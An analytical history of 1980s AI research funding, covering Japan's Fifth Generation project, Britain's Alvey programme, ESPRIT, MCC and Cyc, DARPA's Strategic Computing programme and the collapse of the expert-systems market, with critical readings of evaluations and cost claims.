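In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor whose group had built Dendral and Mycin, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published a book that presented the project to American readers as Japan's challenge to the world. A magazine extract, *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), began with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu and his maxim that knowledge is power. Reviewers passed on its alarm. In the New York Times, Lehmann-Haupt (1983) described the book as pointing "with a trembling finger" at what Japan had undertaken to produce within a decade. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* reported that, if all went to schedule, forty Japanese researchers would unveil machines capable of intelligent reasoning in ten years.

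Feigenbaum wanted the government to respond with "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". According to Communications of the ACM, he argued that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested massively in expert systems. He was America's leading advocate of expert systems and co-founded three companies during the boom, so he had a commercial interest in the remedy he proposed. This does not make the warning dishonest, and Japan's record in cars and memory chips made it plausible.

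Gaines complained that much of the press coverage lumped the Fifth Generation together with a separate MITI-funded project to build a very fast conventional supercomputer. That machine might have taken customers from American firms such as Cray. Because of the confusion, people feared losing an established market to a small institute that had no product. Gaines also noticed that the new money and prestige were "clearly welcome to many in the computing industry", and asked whether AI was being oversold again, as it had been in the 1960s.

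John McCarthy reviewed the book for the April 1984 issue of *Reason*, and Haddad (1984), *fifth generation*, reproduces the review in a post to an internet discussion group. McCarthy thought that building parallel machines for logic was straightforward engineering and would succeed. He doubted that ten years would be enough to shift the whole use of computers towards reasoning, because some of the goals needed scientific discoveries, which nobody can schedule. Common sense was his own subject, and when he visited ICOT he asked who was working on it and learned that nobody was. He also noted that the project's forty engineers were a tiny part of Japan's computer research, and he objected to language suggesting that only one country's industry could survive.

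His visit was a cheap check on the project, and it produced a largely correct forecast about eight years before the official evaluation. But it came too late to affect the main decisions. By the time the review appeared, Britain had started its programme, American companies had formed their consortium, and DARPA had announced Strategic Computing.

### Britain and Europe answer

British officials had already been arguing about a national programme, but quarrels between government departments and hostility between university and industrial researchers had blocked it, according to The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*. A committee under John Alvey, head of research at British Telecom, broke the deadlock with a report in 1982, and the Alvey programme began in June 1983. It had £350 million for five years, almost half of it to come from industry. A speaker in a House of Lords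 debate said that Japan's project had "marked a new epoch" (Hansard, 1984). The Alvey programme's stated aims were to apply the technology where existing systems had proved inadequate and to raise productivity in industries that depended on information.

The Scientist converted Alvey's budget to $630 million. Even if the state paid only half, it spent over $60 million a year, while MITI's spending on the Fifth Generation project averaged less than $40 million a year, even at the exchange rate that makes the figure largest. The comparison is rough because Alvey also covered chips and software engineering, but Britain does not appear to have been struggling to match Japan's spending.

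As the Alvey programme neared its end, its supporters asked for much more money. Stansell's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* reported that a committee of officials, industrialists and academics wanted $800 million for further research and $700 million for applications over five years. In October 1987, an MP asked why the government had not announced a successor. The minister replied that the government was considering the recommendations as part of a wider review of its research priorities (Hansard, *Alvey Programme*). No successor on anything like that scale followed.

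Ministers dropped Alvey's large successor in 1987, before they had the final evidence on Alvey itself. The National Audit Office examined the programme's value for money in *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology*, published in March 1988. Alvey was due to finish that June (Keliher 1987, *Policy-Making in Information Technology*), and the full official evaluation, Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology*, appeared in 1991. Rivalry with Japan had led the Treasury to release money in 1983, but it did not secure funding for the successor.

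Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey until 1987, later conceded that it had less impact than it might have had, but credited it with bringing firms and universities together and training a pool of skilled people. His explanation, in *Look Back in Alvey*, is that paying for research and development cannot by itself create a high-technology industry. This is believable, but it is also the explanation most favourable to the research programme, because it places the failure at a stage for which he was not responsible.

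The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, began in 1984 and was far bigger, at about $5.6 billion by one later count. It paid companies and universities from different countries to work together on chips, software and computing generally. Unlike Alvey, it continued, with several renewals during the 1990s. The British computer scientist Philip Treleaven thought that Japan's greatest influence abroad was on how governments organised research. He recalled in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that before 1981 European companies and universities had very little contact, even within one country. Because ESPRIT aimed at collaboration, the Community could count each joint project as a success whatever happened to Japanese computers, so it had little reason to stop when Japan's results were disappointing.

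### MCC and the price of Cyc

American companies responded with the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, led by Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency. By January 1984 it had 13 members, including Motorola, Honeywell and Digital Equipment, and expected to spend between $50 million and $100 million a year (Multinational Monitor, 1984). Each founding company paid $500,000 to join and subscribed separately to the projects it wanted (Texas Monthly, *Is MCC Obsolete*).

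The National Academies put MCC's budget at about $55 million a year, almost all of it private. The federal government's main contribution was a 1984 law that relaxed antitrust rules for joint research. The description of MCC in Communications of the ACM as a consortium "sponsored by the U.S. government" is therefore misleading for most of the 1980s.

The consortium's most famous project was Cyc, Doug Lenat's attempt to write down common sense by hand. Communications of the ACM states that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC for it. Neither number can be right. MCC's private income peaked at a little over $60 million a year, so its members gave it perhaps $600 million in its first ten years for all its work, including chip packaging and design tools. If Cyc had taken $500 million, perhaps $100 million would have been left for everything else.

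Lenat's own account suggests a far smaller project. He wrote in *CYC* (1995) that a "person-century of effort" had gone into it since 1984, which 400 researchers would have supplied in three months. At a generous $200,000 per person per year, that work would cost $20 million. Even if Lenat left out four-fifths of the labour, the total would be about $100 million. MCC as a whole employed about 400 people, so most likely somebody attributed the consortium's staff and its decade of spending to its best-known project.

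The correction matters because Cyc is often cited as an example of rivalry wasting money. It is one, but a more modest one. Fear of Japan led to the creation of MCC, which gave Lenat unusual freedom. He told MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) that for ten years his managers reported to MCC only once or twice a year, and nobody seems to have set an interim test that Cyc could fail. Lenat had expected Cyc to know enough to learn by reading from the mid-1990s. In 1995 he wrote that it was moving towards that point, and in 2005 he thought the wider goal could easily take another two decades.

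MCC's member companies disciplined the consortium itself more harshly, since they could stop subscribing. By 1994 their support had fallen to less than half its peak while government funding had steadily risen, according to Werner (1994), in *He Built It, But They Didn't Come*. Cycorp, which took over Cyc that year, won its first large government contract in 1996, and federal agencies went on to supply about half its revenue. Japan's project was over by then, so the race that had started Cyc was no longer sustaining it. Lenat admitted that only about half of the money moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

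### Tokyo, June 1992

American scientists got their first look at ICOT's hardware in 1989, at the Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The machine was about the size of two refrigerators and had 16 processors. ICOT said that it also had one with 64, which was too heavy to bring. The Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* recalled the "multibillion-dollar effort" that Japan had announced to build a computer that could think and talk, and reported that this one didn't talk. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's director, replied that its main goal was now parallel processing and the programming that went with it, and that by this standard progress was very satisfactory. Argonne's scientists were impressed, but Fuchi had redefined success to fit the part of the plan that was working.

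The formal evaluation came in June 1992, at a workshop during ICOT's closing conference. Shapiro, one of the foreign scientists invited to assess the project, called the occasion "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the room. He described a "Logic Programming Mafia" who stood up one after another, praised the project and urged the officials to extend ICOT. He then partly retracted this, saying that as far as he knew the speakers had not coordinated, so perhaps they agreed because they were right.

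A simpler explanation is that the speakers had spent the decade on the same approach, and many of them had worked with ICOT. Shapiro was no exception, since Furukawa names a language Shapiro had designed as one of the inspirations for ICOT's own. Still, his report is the most useful of them. He thought ICOT had met its technological goals, but he had hoped that by 1992 it would have shown beyond doubt that logic programming was superior, with commercial products on the way. Its applications showed only that the approach was practical. ICOT had written them itself, which he called an artificial setup, and he thought the people who needed the software should have written it. He proposed about fifty research grants of 10 million yen a year each, for groups anywhere in the world that would use the software.

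Wolfgang Bibel of Darmstadt was more enthusiastic. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) called the project an "outstanding success", based on an estimate of how the world differed from what it would have been without the project. He considered this the scientist's way of judging it and rejected three others as unsuitable for basic research. An accountant would check the original targets one by one, a journalist would ask whether the project had met public expectations, and an economist would look for economic impact, which was "probably close to zero" and would make the project a total failure.

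Bibel reported that some programs ran nearly N times faster on N processors, and that ICOT had written a complete operating system in a logic language, which many people had thought impossible. These findings are solid. He also claimed that logic made software orders of magnitude easier to write, but he based this on how much ICOT had produced in two and a half years and cited no trial in which comparable teams wrote the same program in a logic language and a conventional one. He conceded that ordinary machines might improve so quickly that they cancelled the advantage of special hardware before it was ready, but he still expected special machines to win in the end.

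Bibel admitted that he might seem biased, and asked "what is wrong with sharing similar visions in science?" Nothing is wrong with it in a collaborator, but an evaluator who shares the vision never asks whether it was worth having. Bibel had visited ICOT in 1990, while it was planning its last stage, and had encouraged it to emphasise automated theorem proving, his own field. Two years later he cited its theorem prover as evidence of the project's success.

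Evan Tick of the University of Oregon, a former visiting researcher at ICOT, wrote mainly about its people in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick 1992). He described engineers from competing companies who learned to share ideas, an unusually high number of doctorates, and researchers who changed employers in a country where most people stayed with one for life. He acknowledged that these opinions were unsubstantiated and that ICOT's hardware makers could presumably have learned microprocessor design on a more conventional machine. He wanted Japan to found a permanent institute of computer science. Bibel wanted ICOT to continue for about five more years.

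The reviewers are credible on technical matters because they understood the machines, had run or watched the programs, and would have been embarrassed in front of colleagues by an error about the speed of a processor. There is also good reason to believe them when they conceded something against their own interest, such as the lack of economic impact or the failure to prove superiority. But they were badly placed to judge whether 54 billion yen would have done more good elsewhere, since each proposed spending more money on work like his own. Their agreement about ICOT's future adds little because nobody who would have disagreed was invited. None of the three reports includes anything like ALPAC's blind ratings or price comparisons.

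Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, credited ICOT with an excellent system for parallel logic programming and a speed of 150 million inferences per second, near the bottom of the planned range. But the applications never got beyond demonstrations. Customers saw nothing they wanted, the software depended on a language outside the mainstream, and the manufacturers who had lent their engineers became disenchanted. This verdict carries some weight because Feigenbaum had told Americans ten years earlier that this technology would decide the future of computing. The paper also includes the view of the companies that would have had to sell the machines, which was missing from the 1992 workshop.

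Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, defend the project as basic research for the world's benefit and argue that industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". The planners did say that they wanted to move beyond catching up, and MITI gave the software away. However, Shapiro's 1982 notes describe the ultimate goal as systems suited to the major computer applications of the next decade, a practical goal that the project did not meet. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that the project spread knowledge well between companies, but doubted that it could serve as a model for others.

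### How it ended

MITI extended the project, though it did not give the workshop's speakers what they wanted. Partway through the last stage of the ten-year plan, the ministry added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvements. It then paid for a two-year follow-on that ended in March 1995. The follow-on dealt with the most common technical complaint, that ICOT's software ran properly only on ICOT's own machines. Kahaner reports a plan to move the software to ordinary Unix computers and release it free. The project made this sensible change of direction while it still had money.

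MITI let ICOT close even though competition from Europe, which was still funding ESPRIT, might have given it an excuse to continue, and evaluators warned that the results would vanish without the institute. The ministry had to negotiate the budget with the Ministry of Finance every year, and the original plan had a final date, so it could easily end the project on time without finding that the work had failed. As a result, nobody in Tokyo had to say publicly which of the promises of 1981 had been wrong.

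## Did the American response to Japan keep its funding regardless of results?

Japan ended the main phase of its Fifth Generation project with a conference and foreign evaluators. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme ended on 30 June 1993, and according to Roland and Shiman only the accountants noticed. By then DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on it, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project.

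The main source on the programme is the two historians' book, which DARPA commissioned. A new office director then withdrew the money, reasoning that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. The historians never saw all the records they asked for, and they got better documents from the attics and garages of former employees than from DARPA.

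### What DARPA sold to Congress

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's information processing office, conceived the programme as a pyramid. Its layers, from bottom to top, were shared services for researchers (such as a workshop that made small batches of experimental chips), microelectronics, new kinds of computer, AI software, and machine intelligence. Better chips would make powerful parallel computers possible, and these would run AI programs too demanding for existing machines.

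DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Congress would fund the program unless DARPA said what commanders in the field would get, and when. Kahn thought research was too uncertain for that, but Cooper got his way. The plan of October 1983 included three military applications with a timetable: a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders plan battles. Cooper tied the plan to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries about Japan. Roland and Shiman judge that Japan alarmed many members of Congress more than the Soviet Union did.

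DARPA's plan assumed that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved, according to *Communications of the ACM*. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA promised systems with 30,000 rules that would apply 12,000 a second, according to a passage of the history quoted in the online review *ARPA and SCI*.

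A faster computer could apply more rules per second, but people still had to write the rules. Writing the 475 rules of Mycin, the medical system, had taken 20 person-years, and at that rate 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200. DARPA therefore paid two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to build general tools for making expert systems, and hoped the tools would serve all three applications.

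The timetable was also a problem, because DARPA expected the research to supply parts for the applications but for political reasons could not wait for it, so the applications began first. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract for the vehicle in August 1984, while several of the groups doing the underlying computer vision research got their contracts a year or more later.

### The vehicle that passed its tests

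DARPA wanted the autonomous land vehicle to travel about 50 kilometres over rough country, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It estimated that the vision system alone would need at least 250 times the computing speed available in 1983. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked vision researchers what milestones were reasonable and, by his own account, raised them by about 20 per cent. When they objected, he compromised on a schedule they still considered too hard.

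DARPA added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first one planned, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. The vehicle had to follow a paved road for a kilometre, and could drive blind for up to a quarter of the way. It covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, slower than walking pace, and steered by sight for 870 of those seconds. That November it passed a harder test, with a sharp bend, a turn at a junction, speeds of up to 10 kilometres an hour and no blind driving. In 1986 it reached 20 kilometres an hour on a longer track with some obstacles, according to the Good Science Project, a group that studies research funding. In the summer of 1987 it made its first long off-road drive, past gullies, bushes and rocks, on a route chosen by its own software.

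The vehicle therefore met its early targets, but its behaviour varied from one day to the next. Shadows, mud on the road and low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac all confused it. The University of Maryland wrote four road-following programs for it. The first worked in the laboratory but not on the road, the second needed flat ground and the third failed on curves. The fourth handled curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Another contractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a car park. Martin Marietta's engineers spent months preparing for each demonstration and had little time to try the universities' experimental software, although testing that software was one of the vehicle's main purposes.

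After a demonstration in November 1987, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project and concluded, in effect, that its milestones had been measuring the wrong thing. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the programme "too much demo-driven", because they were picking from existing techniques instead of using the new research. Kanade had a stake in the matter, since he was a leading figure in the vision research behind Navlab, his university's self-driving van, which DARPA also funded. But the history of the road-following programs supports his criticism.

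DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, but few used it. The test bed alone would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year, on top of the $13 million spent on the first phase. The Army, which might have defended the project, had never asked for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white. In April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency, DARPA cancelled the project.

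### The pilot's associate and the fleet

The Air Force, by contrast, wanted its application, the pilot's associate, from the start. The system would combine five expert systems to monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics, revise the mission plan and communicate with the pilot, who would give it some commands by voice. In February 1986 DARPA chose two teams, awarding $13.2 million to Lockheed's and $8.8 million to McDonnell's. The companies also put in their own money, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the next American fighter.

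The crucial test came in March 1988, in a simulated cockpit. McDonnell's team did badly, but Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight. The planners had expected it to be slow at this stage and were counting on faster computers.

DARPA then told the team to stop experimenting and build a finished product for an existing aircraft with existing computers, and it moved the project out of Strategic Computing. In 1986 a presidential commission had urged the agency to produce more prototypes for use in the field, and DARPA was under pressure to comply. The Good Science Project presents the change as the Air Force's own choice after a successful test, but Roland and Shiman describe an order from DARPA that shocked the people doing the work. Their version is more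 credible because they rely partly on Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project.

The engineers responded by choosing safer designs. DARPA's final demonstration, in June 1992, was officially an "unqualified success", but Lizza called the behaviour of the cockpit displays "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No pilot's associate had entered service by the end of the decade. The system could not reliably recognise an opponent's manoeuvres or predict where they would lead, and more freedom might not have solved these technical problems. But DARPA took that freedom away after the project's best result, so the decision was not a response to failure.

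The naval work came closest to what DARPA had promised. Al Brandenstein, its manager, had a room set up near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and supplied it with the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried out each prototype there and told the developers what to change. The first of five planned expert systems tracked which ships were ready and helped assign them. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and it did in 90 minutes work that had taken the staff about 15 hours. Of the other four, only a program for comparing American and hostile forces became fully operational.

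A separate system went to sea on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson in 1986. It could not keep up with events, but the Navy found it useful enough to take on a six-month tour. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they wrote and tested it with invented data and never saw the real data.

The Navy's officers gave the program a better test than a panel or a demonstration schedule did, because they could see whether it made their existing work quicker. But they were testing a modest product. It tracked the readiness of ships, which was useful for planning but far from the general machine intelligence at the top of Kahn's pyramid.

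### The budget cuts and Schwartz's cuts

Strategic Computing was short of money before anyone had passed judgement on its results. The original plan was for $95 million in 1985 and $150 million a year after that. Roland and Shiman's figures show that it never received the planned amount in any of the years they report:

| Fiscal year | Planned ($ million) | Received ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68.2 |
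| 1986 | 150 | 116 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102.3 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |
| 1990 | 150 | under 100 |

The 1985 shortfall arose mainly because DARPA handed its research on gallium arsenide chips, a possible replacement for silicon, to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. The 1986 cuts came from Congress and the White House. In December 1985 Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget. Of the $116 million that remained for 1986, Congress had reserved $12 million for a computing centre at Syracuse University.

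These cuts mostly fell outside AI. Between January and August 1986, the budget for parallel computers fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. AI's budget fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, then rose to $22.9 million in 1987. AI suffered indirectly, though not because anyone in Congress had decided that expert systems did not work. Some applications never received the parallel machines they were expecting, and Carnegie Mellon got one Navlab van instead of the five it had hoped for.

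In late 1987, Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, became director of the DARPA office that managed most of Strategic Computing. He thought the programme was like a swimmer heading for a fixed point against the current, and that a small agency should instead wait, like a surfer, for a technology that was already moving. He believed that AI was possible in theory, but that its methods failed as problems grew larger and more money would not produce the missing ideas.

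By 1989 Schwartz had cut his office's spending on AI and robotics by about a third, from $47 million to less than $31 million. He ended the contracts with IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, and the budget for expert systems dropped from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. But he gave more money to speech recognition and Navlab, and started a small programme on neural networks.

The technical evidence supported Schwartz's view of expert systems. The applications had never been able to use the companies' general tools. By 1992 Frederick Hayes-Roth, a specialist in expert systems, was writing in an encyclopedia that the field lacked a theory of how to organise knowledge so that such systems could grow. However, the technical correction had begun before Schwartz's cuts. By about 1986 his predecessor, Saul Amarel, himself an AI researcher, had concluded that DARPA should build systems for particular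 tasks instead of general ones, though he also increased the budget for expert systems.

Schwartz's conclusion was more convincing than the way he reached it. When he visited Carnegie Mellon, professors Allen Newell and Raj Reddy showed him measurements of three years' progress in speech, driving and language. Schwartz told them he saw no improvement because he "didn't see any new ideas". He also had a stake in the alternative, having helped design a parallel computer and applied to Strategic Computing for money to build it. But Edward Feigenbaum, whose approach suffered most, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

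Schwartz began cutting AI in 1988, when the programme as a whole had its largest budget, so the federal cuts do not explain his decision. Technical disappointment does not fully explain it either, because other officials with much the same evidence chose differently. Barry Boehm, who succeeded Schwartz in November 1989, had also been sceptical of AI, but he was persuaded that it could produce useful technology and restored the money, with less ambitious aims. Even Craig Fields, who as deputy director had pressed Schwartz to cut further, later restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991. The cut to AI therefore lasted only two or three years.

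### What worked

Speech recognition made the clearest progress. In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a program that recognised 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. By 1987 it could handle 1,000 words with 95 per cent accuracy, but took ten times as long as the speech. By late 1989 a successor, Sphinx, reached 94 per cent accuracy at close to normal speed on standard recordings that DARPA used to compare the teams. A commercial program from Dragon Systems could take dictation at 30 words a minute with a 30,000-word vocabulary, once it had adapted to its user.

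Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA's speech recognition work met or exceeded its 1983 goals. This is fair for the goal of a 10,000-word vocabulary in a quiet office. But the plan also called for a 500-word vocabulary in a noisy setting such as a cockpit. Pilots tested a 200-word system in F-16 fighters, but by Roland and Shiman's own account, the technology still could not cope with noise and stress in 1989.

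Navlab did more for self-driving vehicles than the expensive machine it outlasted. It began in 1986 as a van that moved at 10 centimetres a second and carried its computers and the students who programmed them. In 1988 one of those students, Dean Pomerleau, published a neural network that learned to steer from about 1,200 simulated road images. By 1990 the van was ready for a test on the Pennsylvania Turnpike. In 1995 a later version drove from Washington to San Diego with the computer steering 98 per cent of the way. By then DARPA's plan to carry each advance up the pyramid mattered little, because one of the later Navlabs ran on a laptop that Strategic Computing had not developed.

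*ARPA and SCI* says these vehicles led directly to DARPA's driverless-car races in the 2000s, and through those races to today's robotaxis. This is plausible, and it makes the cancellation of the land vehicle look like a good decision, since DARPA kept the version that was good at research and dropped the one that was good at demonstrations.

The programme's most celebrated success is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped the armed forces plan the movement of troops and equipment. Planners had worked out by hand which ships and aircraft to use, how to load them and where delays would occur, which could take weeks for a large move. DART used expert systems to do this in hours. In 1990, as American forces gathered for the Gulf War, the Army used it to plan the move of a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

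Claims about DART's value have grown with retelling. Roland and Shiman write only that people say DART contributed enough to the war to justify everything spent on AI under Strategic Computing. At the 1986 and 1987 rate of about $20 million a year, AI spending would come to around $200 million over the decade. *ARPA and SCI* restates the claim as DART having saved more than the whole billion-dollar programme had cost. The review also cites a 2002 article by Hedberg, which says Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time of the war, made the still larger claim that DART repaid thirty years of the agency's investment in AI within a few months.

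None of these accounts gives a figure for the savings, and the largest claim comes from the head of the agency that paid for the software. DART was useful and may have been worth many times its own cost, but there is no evidence that it repaid the cost of the programme. It was also one of the small projects Boehm chose after restoring AI's budget, and DARPA might not have funded it if Schwartz's policy had continued.

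### Where the money went

DARPA stopped publishing annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988. In 1989 Stephen Squires, who ran the work on parallel computers, wrote a plan for a second phase in which machine intelligence lost its place at the top of the pyramid and became a branch of software. DARPA never released it. In 1990 Fields, by then the agency's director, testified at the annual budget hearings without mentioning the programme by name. In 1991 DARPA split Schwartz's old office into two, one for AI and one for hardware.

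By that time Squires had a new goal, a computer capable of a trillion operations a second. He and officials from other agencies had been planning a national programme in high-performance computing for what they called "grand challenges", such as forecasting the climate and designing drugs. These problems needed vast amounts of arithmetic, and many of them, unlike most AI problems, were easy to divide among processors. Roland and Shiman think Squires had come to choose problems to suit his machines. For 1992 the White House requested $638 million for high-performance computing across the government, $149 million more than the year before. DARPA was to get $49 million of the increase.

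Some spending stopped, notably on the land vehicle and the expert-system tools. Other spending moved to new sponsors. The missile defence office began supporting DARPA's parallel computers in 1987 and had contributed $209.2 million by 1992. Money also continued to arrive in the Strategic Computing budget, but DARPA used much of it for goals that Congress had not heard about in 1983. If the $150 million a year that the programme's founders planned had continued to 1993, the total would have been about $1.3 billion. The programme received roughly three-quarters of that.

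It is hard to be more exact because Schwartz had merged Strategic Computing's money with the rest of his office's budget. John Alic, reviewing the history in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), complained that it did not show what DARPA and other agencies spent on similar work before and after the programme. He thought it misleading to call the programme a failure, because its aims were so varied and changed so often that no simple measure would fit. This is reasonable for the research as a whole, but DARPA had promised Congress three machines by certain dates, and it was possible to check whether they had arrived.

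The change of name also made it harder to see that DARPA was repeating a mistake of Strategic Computing, which had assumed that better hardware would lead to useful software. In May 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that DARPA had put too much emphasis on hardware and that software was still too primitive to make its parallel computers useful. It also found that DARPA had bought almost exclusively from two favoured makers, Intel and Thinking Machines. Squires lost his job that August, and a year later Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy. According to Alic, 90 per cent of its computers had gone to federal agencies or military contractors. Congress did not ask what had happened to the machines DARPA had promised ten years earlier.

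### Did the rival protect the programme?

Rivalry with Japan helped secure funding in 1983 but did little to protect it from the cuts of 1986. Reagan exempted the Strategic Defense Initiative from those cuts, so other military programmes absorbed its share. DARPA's leaders were also moving money from computing to anti-tank weapons and an aerospace plane. Japan was a commercial rival rather than a military one like the Soviet Union, and the Pentagon put missiles and tanks first when money was short.

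Individual projects had even less protection. Schwartz cut AI while the Fifth Generation project still had several years to run, and he regarded the alarm about Japan as hysteria that had helped to sell an overoptimistic plan. A senior IBM official had told him that IBM spent a billion dollars a year just to keep pace with Japanese mainframes, and Schwartz concluded that DARPA was spending too little to decide the race. Robert Simpson, the manager who fought hardest for AI, defended it with arguments about results and cost that did not depend on what Japan was doing. He gave Schwartz a list of more than 80 systems that were working or in prototype, and said that he could fund AI research for a decade for the price of one bomber.

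Rivalry with Japan did more for the budget as a whole. As the Cold War ended, Fields turned the programme towards technologies with both military and commercial uses, because Japan now worried Washington more than the Soviet Union did. Roland and Shiman credit his changes with saving many projects and most of the money. The campaign for high-performance computing also drew on fear of Japan, whose companies had already taken much of the market for memory chips. But the threat was to supercomputers and chips, and the new money went to them rather than to AI.

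This protection had limits. Advisers to the first President Bush distrusted any policy of helping particular industries, and for two years they resisted a national computing programme. Its supporters decided to emphasise the country's need for better computers, because arguing from competition with other countries would have sounded like industrial policy. Meanwhile Fields used DARPA money to support an American company that had been talking to Japanese investors, and competitors complained to the White House. In April 1990 the administration removed him as director.

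## What did the bust of the late 1980s change in AI research?

While DARPA was cutting its AI budget and then restoring most of it, private customers were giving up on AI for their own reasons. Estimates put investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985, according to Senator. Within a few years, investors had stopped backing the start-ups, and companies were closing or renaming their AI groups. This was the first time a commercial market for AI had collapsed. It is a better test of whether busts correct mistakes than the earlier cuts, because the customers had bought and tried the products.

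### How the market collapsed

The start-ups' main product was the *shell*, an expert system without the rules. An expert system keeps its rules separate from its inference engine, the part of the program that applies them. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford took the medical rules out of Mycin and kept the engine, which could then run rules about any other subject. A company could write one engine and sell it to many customers, as database companies do.

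But most of the cost of an expert system lay in getting knowledge out of specialists and writing it down, not in the engine, and a customer who bought a shell still had to do that work. In 1987 Feigenbaum asked the president of Fujitsu's laboratories, an enthusiast for AI, what he should tell Americans about expert systems. The president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Feigenbaum repeated this at a reunion of the industry's founders, whose discussion appears in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018).

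Early sales hid the problem. Brad Allen of Inference Corporation recalled that his company was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its shell, but he called this an illusion. Federal money had given the first companies a skewed idea of the market, and the buyers were early adopters who tried the software and then decided it was too expensive or they could do the work themselves. Doug Lenat, who sat on Inference's advisory board, remembered customers switching off the shell's advanced features because they did not understand them. The remaining features did not repay the cost.

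Customers who persisted had trouble with the programming language. Most shells were written in Lisp, which was popular in AI laboratories but rare in corporate computing departments. An expert system needed data from the company's other software, so somebody had to connect them in Lisp, and Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis based on more than twenty interviews, concluded that companies put very few of the expert systems of the 1980s into use. The shell makers sent their own staff to help and so became consultancies, whose income can grow only as fast as their payroll. Their investors, who had paid for a software business, pressed them for more products.

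The hardware companies had a different problem, which was competition from ordinary workstations. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., both from MIT, and later Texas Instruments sold workstations with processors designed for Lisp. The language labels each piece of data with its type, which made it slower on ordinary processors. But Sun and Apollo sold general workstations to far more customers, so they could spread the cost of each improvement over many more machines. Their workstations soon ran Lisp fast enough and were much cheaper. According to one insider, Symbolics was slow to see this because colleagues treated anyone who doubted the special hardware as an outsider.

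Maintenance was another problem. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed XCON, the industry's favourite success story, for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Given a customer's order for a VAX computer, the program worked out which components the factory needed to supply and how they fitted together. The first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. By 1989, however, the company had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Communications of the ACM cites DEC's own account, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, for this figure.

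Maintenance probably did not make XCON unprofitable. If each of the 59 people cost DEC $150,000 a year, the team cost about $9 million, less than a quarter of the claimed savings. But few companies sold enough complicated machines to spread such a cost. Paul Harmon, who wrote a newsletter about the industry, pointed out at the reunion that a specialist keeps learning, while rules go out of date within a year or two. A smaller firm would have needed several costly employees to keep the software's rules as current as the knowledge of the specialist it was supposed to replace.

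Customers stopped believing that a general expert-system shell could cheaply automate expertise in any business, and they could say why. They found that the claim was wrong by using the software, before investors left, so the bust was mostly a consequence of the correction.

The founders also drew no common lesson from the bust. At the reunion, the moderator, Burt Grad, kept asking why their industry had vanished when relational databases, which also came out of research laboratories, had made Oracle one of the world's largest software companies. Feigenbaum blamed second-rate managers, since good ones would not join an obscure industry, and IntelliCorp, which he co-founded, went through five chief executives. Peter Friedland, also of IntelliCorp, thought most start-ups disappear within ten years anyway. Lenat blamed tools that were too hard to use, and Harmon thought there had never been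 enough demand. Harmon had the best evidence. He said the companies that sold simpler tools for personal computers were not run by academics, and their sales faded at about the same time.

### Why the warning did not work

In 1984, Drew McDermott described a collapse like this to an audience that included many of the people who would live through it. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that it took place "just as described", but the match was less exact than that.

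| McDermott's worst case | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles fail to roll | DARPA's land vehicle rolled but proved unreliable, and DARPA gave it up; Navlab continued | Roland and Shiman |
| Japan's government immediately gets out of computing | MITI ran the Fifth Generation project for its full term and funded a follow-on until 1995 | Kahaner |
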